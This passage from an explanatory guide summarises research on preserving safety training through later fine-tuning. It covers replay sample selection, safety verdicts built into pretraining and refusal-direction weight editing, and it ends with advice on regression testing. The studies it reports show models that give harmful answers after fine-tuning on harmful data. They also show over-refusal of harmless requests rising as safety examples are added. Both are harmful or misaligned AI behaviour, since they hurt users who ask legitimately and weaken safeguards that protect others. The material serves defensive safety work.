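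Replaying every safety example could take a lot of compute and increase over-refusal, so developers may want a small sample. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how to choose one. They added 50 to 1,000 of the 2,483 safety examples written by Bianchi and colleagues to 20,000 Alpaca instructions.

A classifier sorted the examples into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. The researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, in ten random draws. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

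They then had a language model label the examples by category of harm and compared several ways of choosing examples. The table gives average harm scores for Llama 2 7B, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The score was 2.37 without safety examples.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Even across categories | Even across categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
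| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With 50 or 100 examples, covering the categories evenly made almost no difference by itself, and most of the gain came from choosing refusals. Adding more examples helped more than choosing them well. Judging from the table, 100 selected examples worked about as well as 135 random ones, and with 500, how they were selected hardly mattered.

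The paper's abstract reports up to 41% less harm with 0.05% more data. The 41% matches the result of a related selection method with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. That reduction is relative to adding no safety examples, and adding 100 random ones already reduced harm by 22%.

Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models. Choosing evenly spread refusals instead of random examples lowered the harm score by 0.09 to 0.20 with 50 examples and by 0.02 to 0.23 with 100, though the smallest gain, for Mistral, was within the margin of error. The most relevant results are for Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen 2.5 Instruct, because those models already had safety training that could be lost. Their scores fell by 0.12 to 0.16. The Llama 2 model in the table appears to be the version without safety training, so its scores mainly reflect how well the examples teach safety in the first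 place.

Refusing also raises these scores. Over-refusal rose as the researchers added more safety examples, and Kim and Kim's results suggest that stock refusals would make it worse. A sensible small sample would therefore combine refusals from many categories, worded in different ways, with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and full answers.

### Safety checks built into the original training

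Another approach is to train the safe behaviour in earlier, in the hope that it will be harder for later training to remove. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split ordinary web documents into short segments and used a small classifier to judge each one. After each segment they inserted the verdict, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm, and they ended the text after any unsafe verdict. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned it on chats in the same format. The resulting model writes a verdict after each part of its answer and stops if the verdict is "unsafe".

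After the researchers then fine-tuned the model on school maths problems, it gave no harmful responses on a test of direct harmful requests. When they fine-tuned it on harmful examples instead, it gave harmful responses 7% of the time, compared with more than 75% for a conventionally trained model.

But Li and colleagues helped the method by mixing about 30 of the model's earlier fine-tuning examples into each new dataset and making every answer begin with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without these two measures, the rates were 20.75% after the maths training and 79.5% after the harmful training. The conventional model also got 30 earlier examples, but not the marker. Verdicts in the original training text don't seem necessary for the correction to survive harmless fine-tuning, because a model that learned to write them only in the later stage also stayed safe after the maths training.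 Including them in the original text mainly helped after training on harmful data.

When retraining is not possible, a developer can edit the weights directly. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) strengthened the original model's refusal direction in fine-tuned models. This cut harmful responses to finance requests from 71.8% to 7.0% for a Gemma model, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for a Llama model.

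### What to do after each round

The failing inputs that a developer collected for a correction can also serve as regression tests, which software developers rerun after every change to check that faults they fixed have not returned. The developer should divide these inputs before training, using some for replay and keeping the rest only for testing. All rewordings of one request should go in the same group, because a model that has just been trained on one wording may pass a test on another without having kept the wider correction.

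Each regression input needs several samples. Suppose training on the law firm's letters raises the chance of a harmful answer to one question from 1% to 10%. A single sample would reveal a harmful answer only 10% of the time, while twenty samples would include at least one 88% of the time. Twenty samples would also include at least one 18% of the time if the chance had stayed at 1%, so the firm should compare the total number of harmful answers before and after that training. Both tests should use the same judge and sampling settings.

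A reasonable starting point for replay is a few hundred examples, many of them harmless lookalikes. The developer can then measure harmful responses, refusals of harmless requests and skill at the new task, and adjust the mix accordingly. If two mixes differ by only a few points, it's worth repeating the training with other seeds before choosing one.

The regression test covers only old failures, and further training can create new ones. After each round, the developer therefore also needs to test the model on inputs not used in earlier training or testing, including other phrasings, other languages and longer conversations. The law firm might test a request to draft the letter that persuades the mother to sign. If the model writes the letter, the firm can add the request to its collection of failing inputs and correct the model again before using it.
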